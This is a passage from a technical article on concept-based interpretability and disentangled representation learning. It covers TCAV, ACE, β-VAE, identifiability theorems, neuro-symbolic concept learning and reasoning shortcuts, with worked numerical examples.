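| 4 | (0.2, −1) | 0.16 − 0.6 = −0.44 | no |
| 5 | (2, 1) | 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 | yes |

The TCAV score is 4/5 = 0.8. Photographs 2 and 5 count equally, although the concept has 22 times as much effect on photograph 5.

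Even a set of unrelated images produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues added a significance test. They repeat the procedure with new random images, typically 500 times, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5. If five runs give 0.8, 0.6, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.8, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.141, so *t* = (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.141/√5) ≈ 4.7. The *p*-value is about 0.009, which is below their limit of 0.025. They use half the usual limit of 0.05 to allow for multiple tests. A concept can pass the test without mattering much. With 500 runs and the same standard deviation, an average of 0.52 would also pass.

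Using TCAV, Kim and colleagues found that "striped" mattered for recognizing zebras and "red" for fire engines, and that one network associated aprons with women. To test TCAV more strictly, they wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different shares of wrong captions. They then removed the captions and measured each network's accuracy to find out whether it relied on the picture. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. Highlighted pixels were much less useful. People who looked at them correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

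TCAV also helped explain why a network that graded diabetic eye disease often misclassified grade 1 as grade 2. It showed that a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 was influencing the network's grade 1 predictions, and a doctor wanted to reduce that influence.

### How the examples affect the result

TCAV scores can vary with the choice of random images. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of the vector shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random images. But in their experiments, the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling as *N* grew. They attribute this to some images having a sensitivity close to zero, like photograph 2 above, so that a tiny change in the vector can flip its sign. They recommend averaging many runs with modest numbers of random images, because the variance of the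 average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

Averaging doesn't help if the concept images themselves are unrepresentative. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same scene classifier with two collections of labelled photographs. Network Dissection gave 60 of 123 units very different names depending on the collection. One unit was labelled a "pool table" detector with one collection and a "horse" detector with the other. The researchers also learned vectors for 32 concepts from each collection. The vectors detected their concepts fairly well, but the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was only 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means directions at right angles.

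Two nearly perpendicular directions can both detect a concept if the network stores it more than once. For example, if two units both track red wings perfectly, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) detect them equally well. If the later layers use only the first unit, the TCAV score for cardinals could be 1 along the first direction but would be 0 along the second. The choice of photographs can determine which direction the classifier finds, and so whether the concept appears to matter.

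Correlated concepts cause another problem. In the garden where every red-winged bird sits at a red feeder, a vector for "red wings" would partly detect the feeder. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call this entanglement. When they applied their checks to a published use of TCAV in skin cancer diagnosis, they found that entangled concepts made the results uninterpretable and that the choice of comparison images substantially changed what a vector meant. They also showed that a vector can depend on position, representing "stripes on the left" rather than stripes in general. Vectors for the same concept in different layers can affect the output differently, so the researchers recommend testing several layers and checking how similar the vectors for related concepts are.

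### Present in the network or used by it?

Finding a concept in a representation shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) tested whether networks use single units by switching them off. Removing one unit barely changed overall accuracy but could greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes.

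TCAV also goes beyond detection, because the directional derivative depends on how the later layers respond. But it measures the response to a tiny movement along *v*, which may not correspond to any change a person could make to a photograph. If *v* is entangled, the later layers may be responding to the feeder rather than the wings. The survey *Explainable AI for clinical risk prediction* (2023) describes a more direct test, the Causal Concept Effect. A generative model produces versions of an image with and without the concept, and the researcher compares the network's outputs. This isolates the concept's effect only if the generative model changes nothing else, which is hard to guarantee when concepts usually occur together.

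Ramaswamy and colleagues raised a related doubt about whether networks build their answers from the concepts used to explain them. One explanation for "bathroom" used toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors. All five were harder to learn from the features of a standard image network than "bathroom" itself, so the classifier seems unlikely to have identified the room by first recognizing these objects.

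### Discovering concepts automatically

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has already thought of. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, tried to remove this limit with a method called ACE. It cuts about 50 images of a class into segments at three levels of detail, enlarges each segment to the network's input size, and groups segments with similar representations. It then discards segments that fit their group poorly and calculates a TCAV score for each group. People have to name the groups afterwards.

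The most important group for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Few people would have thought to test "jersey" first, but Ghorbani and colleagues found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training images they checked.

To check that the groups mattered, the researchers added segments to images of 100 classes and removed segments from them. The five most important concepts were enough to recover about 80% of the original accuracy, and removing them made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. They also pasted segments from a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank background. For 20 of the classes, the network recognized more than 80% of these images. The network often recognized a class even when its parts were out of place, whereas Winston's program would have rejected an arch's blocks in the wrong arrangement.

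ACE groups segments by how similar the network's representations of them are, so its groups may not match those a person would make. The segments can be meaningless, and stretching them changes their shapes. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) adds that ACE's concepts are not always faithful to the network. A successor, ICE, replaced the grouping step with matrix factorization, which approximates each representation as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers can measure how much information this approximation loses.

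### Are the concepts enough?

A list of important concepts may still leave out most of what a network uses. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore proposed a completeness score:

completeness = (best accuracy from the concept scores − chance) / (accuracy of the full network − chance).

To calculate the best accuracy, they train a small network to convert the concept scores back into a representation, which the original network's later layers then classify. Suppose a network identifies 50 kinds of animals with 90% accuracy, and accuracy falls to 75% when it uses only the concept scores. Random guessing would be 2% accurate, so the completeness is (75 − 2)/(90 − 2) = 0.83.

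Completeness can reveal concepts that TCAV misses. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. A smooth formula for this is *c*₁ + *c*₂ − 2*c*₁*c*₂. As *c*₁ rises, its value changes at a rate of 1 − 2*c*₂, which is 1 when the second concept is absent and −1 when it is present. If the "yes" cases are split equally between the two concepts, each concept's TCAV score is 0.5, which normally indicates no effect. But if all four combinations are equally common, completeness is 0 with either concept alone and 1 with both. Yeh and colleagues divide the credit between concepts by averaging how much completeness each one adds to every possible set of the others, which gives each concept 0.5 in this example.

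They also searched for directions that were complete and coherent. In a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. One of them matched phrases such as "wasting my time". Adding five such phrases to the end of each review lowered the average score from 0.516 to 0.103, so the network evidently used this concept.

A completeness score of 0.97 does not by itself show that the concepts explain the network's decisions. A network that chooses between two answers computes a single final number, and one concept that copied this number would be fully complete but explain nothing. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that concepts can be complete without making sense to people.

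### Concept directions in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use and extend these methods. Wenkmann and Garreau list versions for video, for single predictions, and for concepts that no flat boundary can separate. They tested their results on language models and on models that combine images and text. They also describe steering, in which researchers add a concept vector to a model's representation while it runs to change its output. Researchers studying large language models now often look for directions with sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions without concept labels.

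Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, put Network Dissection, TCAV and automatic discovery into a common mathematical form. For discovery methods that can rebuild a layer's representation from concept values, they proved that

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ *L* × reconstruction error.

The reconstruction error measures how far the rebuilt representation is from the original. The fidelity error measures how much the network's output changes when it uses the rebuilt version. The completeness error is the smallest error that any predictor could achieve from the concept values. The later layers can magnify a change by at most a factor of *L*. If the reconstruction error is 0.1 and *L* is 3, neither of the other errors can exceed 0.3.

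The guarantee is useful because a program can measure reconstruction without human labels. However, the guarantee can hold even when nobody can understand the concepts. For example, a layer's original units reconstruct the layer perfectly, and they include the unit that responds to both yellow dogs and bathtubs.

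## Learning concepts without labels, 2016 to 2026

Post-hoc methods search for concepts in networks that were not specifically trained to represent them. From about 2016, other researchers tried to train networks so that each number in a representation would match one concept. They assumed that a few separate factors, such as an object's shape, size and position, account for most of the variation between pictures. If a program had to describe pictures compactly, with numbers that vary independently, those numbers might match the factors. Researchers call a representation disentangled if each of its numbers responds to only one factor.

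### The variational autoencoder

Most of this work used the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013. One network, the encoder, compresses an image into a short list of units, and another, the decoder, rebuilds the image from them. For each unit, the encoder produces a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and the decoder receives a random value drawn from that curve. This randomness limits how much information the units can carry, because the decoder will sometimes confuse two images whose curves overlap.

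Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, added one adjustable number, *β*, to the training objective:

E[log *p*(*x*|*z*)] − *β* · D(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*)).

The first term is the average log probability that the decoder assigns to the original image *x* given the random values *z*, so it rewards accurate reconstruction. The second term penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which measures how far the encoder's distribution *q*(*z*|*x*) is from a fixed distribution *p*(*z*) in which every unit varies independently with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

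For a single unit, the distance is ½(*μ*² + *σ*² − 1 − ln *σ*²). It is zero if *μ* = 0 and *σ* = 1, but a unit with those values for every image carries no information about the image. If an image gives *μ* = 2 and *σ* = 0.5, the distance is ½(4 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39) = 2.32. The penalty is *β* times the distance, so it is 2.32 in an ordinary VAE, where *β* = 1, and 9.28 when *β* = 4. With the higher penalty, the unit has to improve the rebuilt image much more to be worth using.

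*A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (2019) proves that raising *β* makes reconstruction worse and the units more independent. But Higgins and colleagues found that disentanglement first rose with *β* and then fell. When *β* was too high, the units could not convey all the factors, so the network combined several of them. The reconstructed images also became blurry, and factors that changed only a few pixels could disappear.

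In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) trained a model on images of white shapes against a black background and gradually raised the limit on how much information it could convey, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). At 3.1 nats, the rebuilt images showed only the position of the shape. Size appeared by 7.3 nats, the kind of shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8.

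Burgess and colleagues suggest that this ordering helps each factor get its own unit. Factors that improve the image by different amounts should be encoded with different precision, and the encoder can only set precision separately for each unit. This doesn't explain how factors that help equally get separate units, such as horizontal and vertical position, which got equal shares of the information in their test. The order also depends on pixels rather than on what people care about. In a photograph of a bird, the color of the background would probably come before the shape of the beak.

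### Early successes

*InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) used a different kind of model, a generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns random numbers into images while a second network learns to distinguish these images from real ones. InfoGAN sets aside a few of the random numbers as a code and trains another network to recover the code from the image, so the generator has to make the code visible in the image.

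For handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues used one code with ten possible values and two continuous codes. The continuous codes came to control the digits' slant and width. The ten values mostly corresponded to the ten digits, and after the researchers matched each value to a digit, the code classified digits with an error rate of 5%. The model was trained without labels, but by giving the code ten values, the researchers had in effect supplied the number of categories.

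Higgins and colleagues proposed a numerical test of disentanglement. They generated 737,280 images of hearts, ovals and squares that varied in position, size and rotation. The test uses pairs of images that match in one factor, such as size, but otherwise vary at random. The value of a unit that tracks size should differ little within pairs matched on size. A linear classifier predicts the shared factor from the average difference in each unit, and its accuracy is the model's score.

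| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| DC-IGN, which uses some labels | 99.3% |
| *β*-VAE with *β* = 4 | 99.2% |
| Principal component analysis | 84.9% |
| InfoGAN | 73.5% |
| Ordinary VAE | 61.6% |
| Raw pixels | 45.8% |

A fairly high score evidently does not require one unit per factor, which is a reason for caution about these scores. Principal component analysis, in the third row, scored higher than InfoGAN and the ordinary VAE. It finds the directions in which the pixels vary most, but Higgins and colleagues write that these directions don't generally match the underlying factors. Even the best *β*-VAE used two units for rotation. Higgins and colleagues also acknowledge that a match with factors people find intuitive is "not guaranteed", although they found it to be very common.

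They also needed very different values of *β*: 4 for the simple shapes, 5 for chairs and 250 for photographs of celebrities. They recommend choosing *β* by using some labelled images or by looking at how the pictures change as each unit varies. Both methods rely on a person who already knows the concepts.

### Why unlabelled images are not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that some such help is unavoidable. Suppose that birds differ in just two independent factors, wing redness *r* and beak length *b*, and that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now define two new numbers:

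*u*₁ = (*r* + *b*)/√2 and *u*₂ = (*b* − *r*)/√2.

If each bird is a point on a graph of *r* against *b*, the points form a round cloud, and the new numbers rotate it by 45 degrees. A round cloud looks the same after a rotation, so *u*₁ and *u*₂ are also independent and follow the same bell curves. A decoder that first undoes the rotation will generate the same pictures with the same frequencies. But if wing redness rises from 0 to 1 and the beak stays the same, *u*₁ rises by 0.71 and *u*₂ falls by 0.71. The new numbers are completely entangled, and it is impossible to tell from unlabelled pictures, however many there are, which description is right.

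The proof extends this to independent factors with other continuous distributions. It converts each factor to a bell curve by matching percentiles, applies the rotation, and converts back. For example, if *r* and *b* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the bird (0.84, 0.5) becomes (1, 0) on the bell curves, (0.71, −0.71) after the rotation, and (0.76, 0.24) after converting back.

A classifier's loss also stays the same when its units are mixed. The theorem shows that requiring independent units doesn't exclude such mixtures. A method could still succeed in practice, because its network's design may happen to favor the right description for real images. Locatello and colleagues therefore tested whether existing methods had this advantage. They trained six methods on seven datasets, with six settings of the main penalty and 50 random seeds for each setting, for a total of 12,600 models. A seed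 determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights.

The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty setting together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. No method was consistently best, and a run with a bad setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

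This matters more because users could not reliably recognize the good runs using measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error. Locatello and colleagues also chose a setting by its score on labelled data, then compared a new run with that setting to a randomly chosen model. On the same dataset and measure, the new run did at least as well 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, which is the situation of someone whose own data has no labels. When the measure also changed, it was 54.9%, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

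The study did not find that models with higher disentanglement scores let classifiers learn from fewer examples, which had been a major argument for disentanglement. This evidence is weaker because few of the models were reliably disentangled. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures don't always identify the same representations as disentangled. The datasets were also simple and mostly artificial, so the study doesn't rule out that richer data would make the task easier.

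### Pairs of images and other clues

Researchers then looked for information that would exclude the rotated descriptions but be easier to obtain than labels for every concept. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) gives eyeglasses as an example. It is easier to collect photographs of different people wearing the same glasses than to define a label for each style.

Locatello, Poole and colleagues showed in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) that pairs of images can be enough even if nobody records what they have in common. For example, if two pictures of birds differ only in wing redness, one number changes in the original description, but both change in the rotated one. A model that must represent each such pair by changing only one number therefore can't use the rotated description.

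Their theorem assumes unlimited data, continuous independent factors and a known number of changes per pair. The pairs must also vary enough in which factors they share to single out each one. Consecutive frames from videos of birds would not meet this condition, because a bird's wing color and beak shape both stay the same throughout a video. The frames could help separate the bird's position from the lighting, but not its wing color from its beak shape.

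In practice, Locatello and colleagues let the program estimate what changed between the two images. It encodes both, treats the units that differ least as shared, and averages their values across the pair. They trained more than 15,000 models on five datasets and found that this method reliably learned disentangled representations, without using labels to choose between models. However, the pairs came from datasets with known factors, which made it easy to ensure that only some factors changed.

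Another clue is an auxiliary variable, an extra observation such as the time or the class of each image. The idea comes from research on independent component analysis, which tries to separate mixed signals into independent sources. Researchers had known since 1999 that independence alone cannot undo nonlinear mixing. But suppose wing redness has a variance of 4 in one family of birds and 1 in another, while beak length has a variance of 1 in both. The points for the first family form an ellipse, and the rotated numbers have a covariance of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 instead of 0, so a model that must keep its units independent within each family can't use them.

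*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) proved a result of this kind by showing that a version of the VAE is identifiable, which means that only one solution fits the data and the assumptions, apart from harmless changes such as reordering the units. But according to *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022), some earlier identifiability results recovered the factors only up to a linear transformation, which is not harmless because it can still mix wing color with beak length.

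The single-cell paper belongs to causal representation learning, in which researchers look for the variables that caused the data and study what happens when one of them changes. An intervention on one cause should leave most of the others unchanged, so comparing data from before and after the intervention can show which variables are separate. The image pairs fit this description too, since Locatello and colleagues treat the second image as the result of an intervention on a few randomly chosen factors.

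### Concepts as conditions on a hidden space

In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) tried to recover only the concepts of interest, since a birdwatcher, for example, needs much less than every cause of a photograph. They assumed that each image *X* comes from a point *Z* in a hidden space, and that a simple concept is a direction *a* in this space. An image has the concept at strength *b* if its score along the direction, ⟨*a*, *Z*⟩, equals *b*.

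In the first section's example, the direction (0, 0.8, 0.6) gave the point (0.5, 2, 1) a score of 2.2 for "red wings". The point (9, 2, 1) has the same score, and so does every other point on the plane where 0.8*z₂ + 0.6*z₃ = 2.2. On this definition, the images for all these points have equally red wings, whatever else differs between them. The mapping from points to images can be arbitrarily complicated, provided it is smooth and different points give different images.

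The data consist of one general collection of images and several filtered ones. A filtered collection favors images close to a chosen strength. If the filter's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, an image that misses the target by 0.5 is 61% as likely to pass as one that matches it exactly, and an image that misses by 1 is 14% as likely. Rajendran and colleagues proved that *n* simple concepts are typically identifiable from *n* + 2 collections. For two concepts, these four would do:

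| Collection | Wing redness | Beak length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | any |
| 2 | about 2 | any |
| 3 | any | about 1 |
| 4 | about 3 | about 2 |

The theorem requires that no concept's direction be a weighted sum of the others, and that the filters' noise follow a bell curve with the same spread for every concept. For each pair of concepts, some collection must filter on the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse. The strengths must also vary enough, a condition that would fail if the fourth collection used 2 and 1 again.

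The proof uses the ratio of how common an image is in a filtered collection to how common it is in the general one. The logarithm of this ratio is a quadratic function of the image's concept scores, and comparing enough collections isolates each score. The order, scale and zero point of the scores remain unknown. Earlier guarantees usually needed about as many datasets as the hidden space has dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions and five concepts of interest, they would need roughly 1,000 datasets, while this proof needs seven.

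The program doesn't need to know which concepts each collection was filtered on, but somebody has to put together a set of birds with similarly red wings. Choosing these images is less work than labelling every photograph, but it still relies on human judgment about the concept, so the program isn't learning from raw data alone.

To test the theory, Rajendran and colleagues trained networks to tell filtered collections of artificial data from general ones, with two to four concepts in hidden spaces of three to eight dimensions. The recovered values explained 94% to 99% of the variation in the true ones. The average one-to-one correlation between recovered and true concepts was lower in most tests, at 0.86 to 0.98, which suggests that some mixing remained even in these small problems.

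They also applied the framework to LLaMA, a language model with seven billion parameters. They assumed that the model already represented truthfulness along a direction and shifted its representations to make its answers more truthful. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness was 25.7% without a shift, 28.8% with an existing method and 29.5% with theirs, but their method disturbed the model's other predictions more than the existing one did. The experiment shows a possible use of concept directions, but it doesn't test the identifiability theorem.

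### Learning by comparing classes

*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) dropped the assumption that concepts correspond to flat surfaces. Its method needs images labelled by class, such as "shark" or "turtle", but no concept labels. Suppose sharks and turtles both live in the ocean, but only sharks are sleek predators and only turtles have shells. Comparing the two classes can separate what is unique to sharks (being sleek and being a predator) from what turtles have. It can't separate "sleek" from "predator", because both occur only in sharks.

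Zheng and colleagues need a condition they call structural diversity to recover every class-related concept individually. For each concept, there must be a group of classes in which exactly one class has that concept and the other classes together have all the remaining concepts. Adding a sleek fish that isn't a predator would meet this condition for "predator", because the turtle and the fish together have all the other concepts. The condition fails for dog breeds that all bark and have fur. Even then, the theory guarantees that concepts with enough contrast can be separated.

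The guarantee also assumes that the concepts are independent within each class, as wings and feathers might be once we know that an animal is a bird, and that training favors models with few links between classes and concepts. On artificial data that met the conditions, the method recovered the concepts more accurately than a comparison model did on data without the required structure.

Zheng and colleagues also trained models on real images. With pictures of clothes, changing one number altered a pullover's sleeve length, and changing another altered the width of its shoulders. These results are encouraging, but the researchers picked out the numbers that varied most and named them by looking at the pictures. Nobody knows the true factors behind a photograph of a pullover, so the results can't confirm that the method found them.

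### From identifiable to understandable

An identifiability theorem concerns the factors that produced the data, and it doesn't guarantee that people have words for them. Marconato and colleagues describe how a person could attach words to a machine's units, given a display of the units and a set of knobs that each control one factor in the world. The person would turn the knob for wing redness, see which unit responds and name that unit "wing redness".

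This works well under two conditions, which Marconato and colleagues call alignment:

- Each unit depends on only one factor, so it stays still when the person turns any other knob.
- The unit's average value always rises, or always falls, as the person turns its knob in one direction.

The rotated description of birds fails the first condition because both numbers change when the person turns either knob. A unit that fails this condition can also carry information that its name doesn't suggest, a problem called leakage.

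The first condition is equivalent to disentanglement, so alignment is a stronger requirement. Suppose redness runs from 0 for brown wings to 1 for bright red ones, and a unit measures how far redness is from 0.5. The unit is disentangled because it depends only on redness, but it has the same value for brown and bright red wings. Identifiability theorems rule out this case if they guarantee recovery of each factor up to a continuous, invertible function, since such a function must either always increase or always decrease. They don't guarantee alignment for categorical factors, whose values can be recovered in any order.

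A harder problem is that the factors behind the data may not match the concepts people use. An apple's ripeness depends on biological processes that most people could not describe, though they can easily see that it is red. A model that recovered those processes perfectly would satisfy the theorem, but a shopper would still not understand its concepts. Marconato and colleagues therefore apply the two conditions to the match between the machine's units and a particular person's concepts. Checking that match requires examples that the person has labelled or at least recognized, so naming the concepts still requires labels even if a model can be trained without them.

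### Explanations made of examples

Another family of methods learns concepts while training a classifier, without concept labels. In 2018 David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola proposed self-explaining neural networks. Such a network computes a few concept values, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. The weights can differ between photographs, but training penalizes abrupt changes, so similar photographs get similar explanations. Training also encourages the network to use few concepts for each photograph. People work out what a concept means by looking at the training photographs that give it the highest values.

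Part-prototype networks, which Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, explain their decisions by comparison. The network learns a set of prototypes, each tied to a patch of a training photograph. In a new photograph of a bird, it finds the patch most similar to each prototype and uses the similarities to choose a species. An explanation might show that the bird's wing resembles the wing of a cardinal in a training photograph.

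These explanations look natural, but a matching pair of patches is ambiguous in the same way as highlighted pixels. Two wings could match because of their color, shape or feather pattern. Marconato and colleagues consider it unclear how sparse concepts or similarity to training examples relate to interpretability. They cite cases where learned concepts respond to parts of an image with no obvious meaning.

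The network's measure of similarity can also differ from a person's judgment. In 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that small, deliberate pixel changes could make a part-prototype network match patches that look nothing alike to people. Even the faint marks left by JPEG compression, the usual way of shrinking photo files, could cause wrong matches.

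## Learning concepts through logical rules, 2015 to 2026

A program can't learn from unlabelled images alone which concepts people use, so some researchers added more human knowledge by writing down how concepts combine, as drawing procedures or logical rules. The program then learned to connect the symbols for those concepts to pixels. Harnad proposed a similar division in 1990 for the symbol grounding problem.

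### Characters as programs

In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) treated a handwritten character as a small program for drawing it. They collected Omniglot, a dataset of images and pen movements for 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems. In their method, Bayesian program learning (BPL), a program lists the character's strokes, splits each stroke into simpler movements, and specifies where each stroke starts, for example at the end of an earlier one. Each run adds small random changes, so the same program produces slightly different drawings.

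Given one image, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL) searches for programs that could have drawn it. It scores each program by multiplying its prior probability, meaning how probable it was before seeing the image, by the probability that it would produce the image. Suppose a two-stroke program for the letter T has a prior probability of 0.01 and gives the image a probability of 0.2. A program that builds the T from five short dashes might fit better, at 0.4, but have a prior probability of only 0.00001. The scores are 0.002 and 0.000004, so BPL ranks the two-stroke program higher. It learns these prior probabilities from the images and pen movements of 30 alphabets.

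In the one-shot test, people and programs were given one image of a character from a new alphabet and had to find the same character among 20 from that alphabet. The error rate was 4.5% for people, 3.3% for Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), 13.5% for an ordinary image network and 8.0% for a network designed for this kind of comparison. People answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy, so BPL may not be better than a careful person. When Lake and colleagues allowed BPL only one stroke per character, its error rate rose to 14.0%, which suggests that building characters from parts matters. BPL could also draw new examples of a character, and judges who compared these with people's drawings identified the machine 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

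Neural networks have since solved the recognition test, although some early successes were on an easier version. In a 2019 review, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, in *The Omniglot challenge*, retested a leading network that had made 4.0% errors when the 20 characters came from different alphabets. On the original test it made 13.7%. Polis and Ilin (2021), in *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*, then beat BPL with a network that compares two images part by part. The table gives error rates without artificially enlarged training data:

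| Learner | 30 training alphabets | 5 training alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | not applicable |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Ordinary image network (2015) | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Network retested in 2019 | 13.7% | 30.1% |
| Polis and Ilin's network | 2.5% | 21% |

Polis and Ilin's network made no errors with 30 alphabets when it could match all 20 pairs jointly, using the fact that each character appeared once. People did not have this help. With five alphabets, the network beat BPL only when it used both joint matching and rotated copies of the training characters.

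Recognition doesn't require a drawing program either. Yu, Mineyev and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from One and Only One Shot*, treated each image as if it were painted on a rubber sheet, and measured how much the sheet had to distort to turn one character into another. This method had a 6.75% error rate without any training alphabets. But recognition was only one of the five Omniglot tasks, which also included drawing new examples and inventing characters for an alphabet. As of 2019, no new algorithm had attempted all five. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) still described limited success in getting one model to both classify and generate characters.

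A person can follow a BPL program stroke by stroke, but the researchers supplied both the pen recordings and the idea of strokes. Nobody has a comparably simple procedure for producing a photograph of a bird.

### Concepts from questions and sums

The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, which Jiayuan Mao and colleagues presented in 2019, learned colors and shapes from questions and answers about pictures of simple objects. One part of the program translates a question such as "How many red things are there?" into steps that select the red objects and then count them. A neural network turns each object into a list of numbers, and the word "red" has its own list. The more similar the two lists are, the higher the probability the program assigns to the object being red.

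If three objects have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 of being red, the count is their sum, 1.8. If the right answer is 2, training adjusts the lists to bring the count closer to 2. The translator also learns to favor translations that lead to correct answers. Nobody labeled individual objects as red, but people chose the possible steps and supplied a trained object detector.

The program answered about 99% of the questions in a standard test correctly, and it remained accurate when trained on a tenth of the pictures. The questions also constrained what the words could mean. If a picture has two red objects and one blue one, a program that swapped the colors would count one red object instead of two.

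DeepProbLog, a programming language that Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, combines neural networks with logical rules and probabilities. In its best-known test, it learns to read handwritten digits from pairs of images labelled only with their sum. The network gives each image a probability for every digit, and the rule of addition is part of the program. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, write the probability of an answer *y* as

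*p*(*y*|*x*) = Σ *p*(*c*|*x*),

where the sum covers every combination of concepts *c* that gives *y* under the rules. For two digits that add up to 3, the network's probabilities might be:

| First digit | Second digit | Probability of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 × 0.1 = 0 |

The total is 0.43, so the loss is −ln 0.43 = 0.84. Backpropagation through this calculation mainly makes the network more confident that the digits are 1 and 2. DeepProbLog got about 97% of sums right on new images and could then add longer numbers using the same digit reader.

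The sums are enough to identify the digits if the network reads each image separately and the training data include every pair of digits. When both images show the same digit *d*, the sum is 2*d*, which is different for every digit. A network that consistently read 4 as 5 would therefore get 4 + 4 wrong.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

Other rules don't identify the concepts. Suppose each image shows a 0 or a 1, and the label is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets every label right:

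| True digits | Correct label | Digits the network reads | Its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, meaning that the model's answers are accurate and obey the rules but its concepts are wrong. More data can't help here because the table already contains every combination. *Learning Through Concepts* (Vemuri, 2026) gives an example of the same problem from nature. Arctic foxes have white or brown fur depending on conditions, so a program trained only to recognize them by that rule could swap the two colors without making a mistake.

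If the network reads both digits together, there are many more shortcuts. Two pairs of digits have label 0, and the network can read each of them as either one, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities. The same is true for label 1. That makes 4 × 4 = 16 ways to get every label right, and 15 of them misread at least one pair. If the same network reads each image separately, the only shortcut left is the one in the table.

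A self-driving car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light has a similar problem. Three of the four combinations of these concepts mean "stop", and the network can interpret each of the three as any of the three and still choose the right action. That gives 3³ = 27 possible assignments, of which 26 are wrong. One of the wrong assignments treats pedestrians as red lights. If someone reuses that network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive into pedestrians.

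### When shortcuts arise

Marconato and colleagues identify four things that determine whether a task has shortcuts, one of which is the rule. If the label is 2*c*₁ + *c*₂ for two yes-or-no concepts, the four combinations give 0, 1, 2 and 3, so each label determines the values of both concepts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. For example, flipping both digits doesn't change their exclusive-or.

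The training data also matter. Suppose the only examples are images of 4 and 5, labelled with their sum, 9, and images of 3 and 2, labelled 5. The network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules out every wrong reading.

The other two factors are the loss and the network's design. A loss that also rewards reconstructing the input penalizes a network for treating two different digits as the same one, and a network that processes each image separately can't mix up the images. If no wrong assignment of concepts remains consistent with the rules and labels, and the model can't reach a perfect score by spreading probability across assignments that give different answers, a perfect score on the labels guarantees correct concepts. This identifiability result assumes unlimited data.

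Some programs use rules only as constraints, which allows a cruder shortcut. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes models that satisfy constraints trivially without learning the intended concepts. For example, a network that never detects a pedestrian can't violate the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop".

### How common they are

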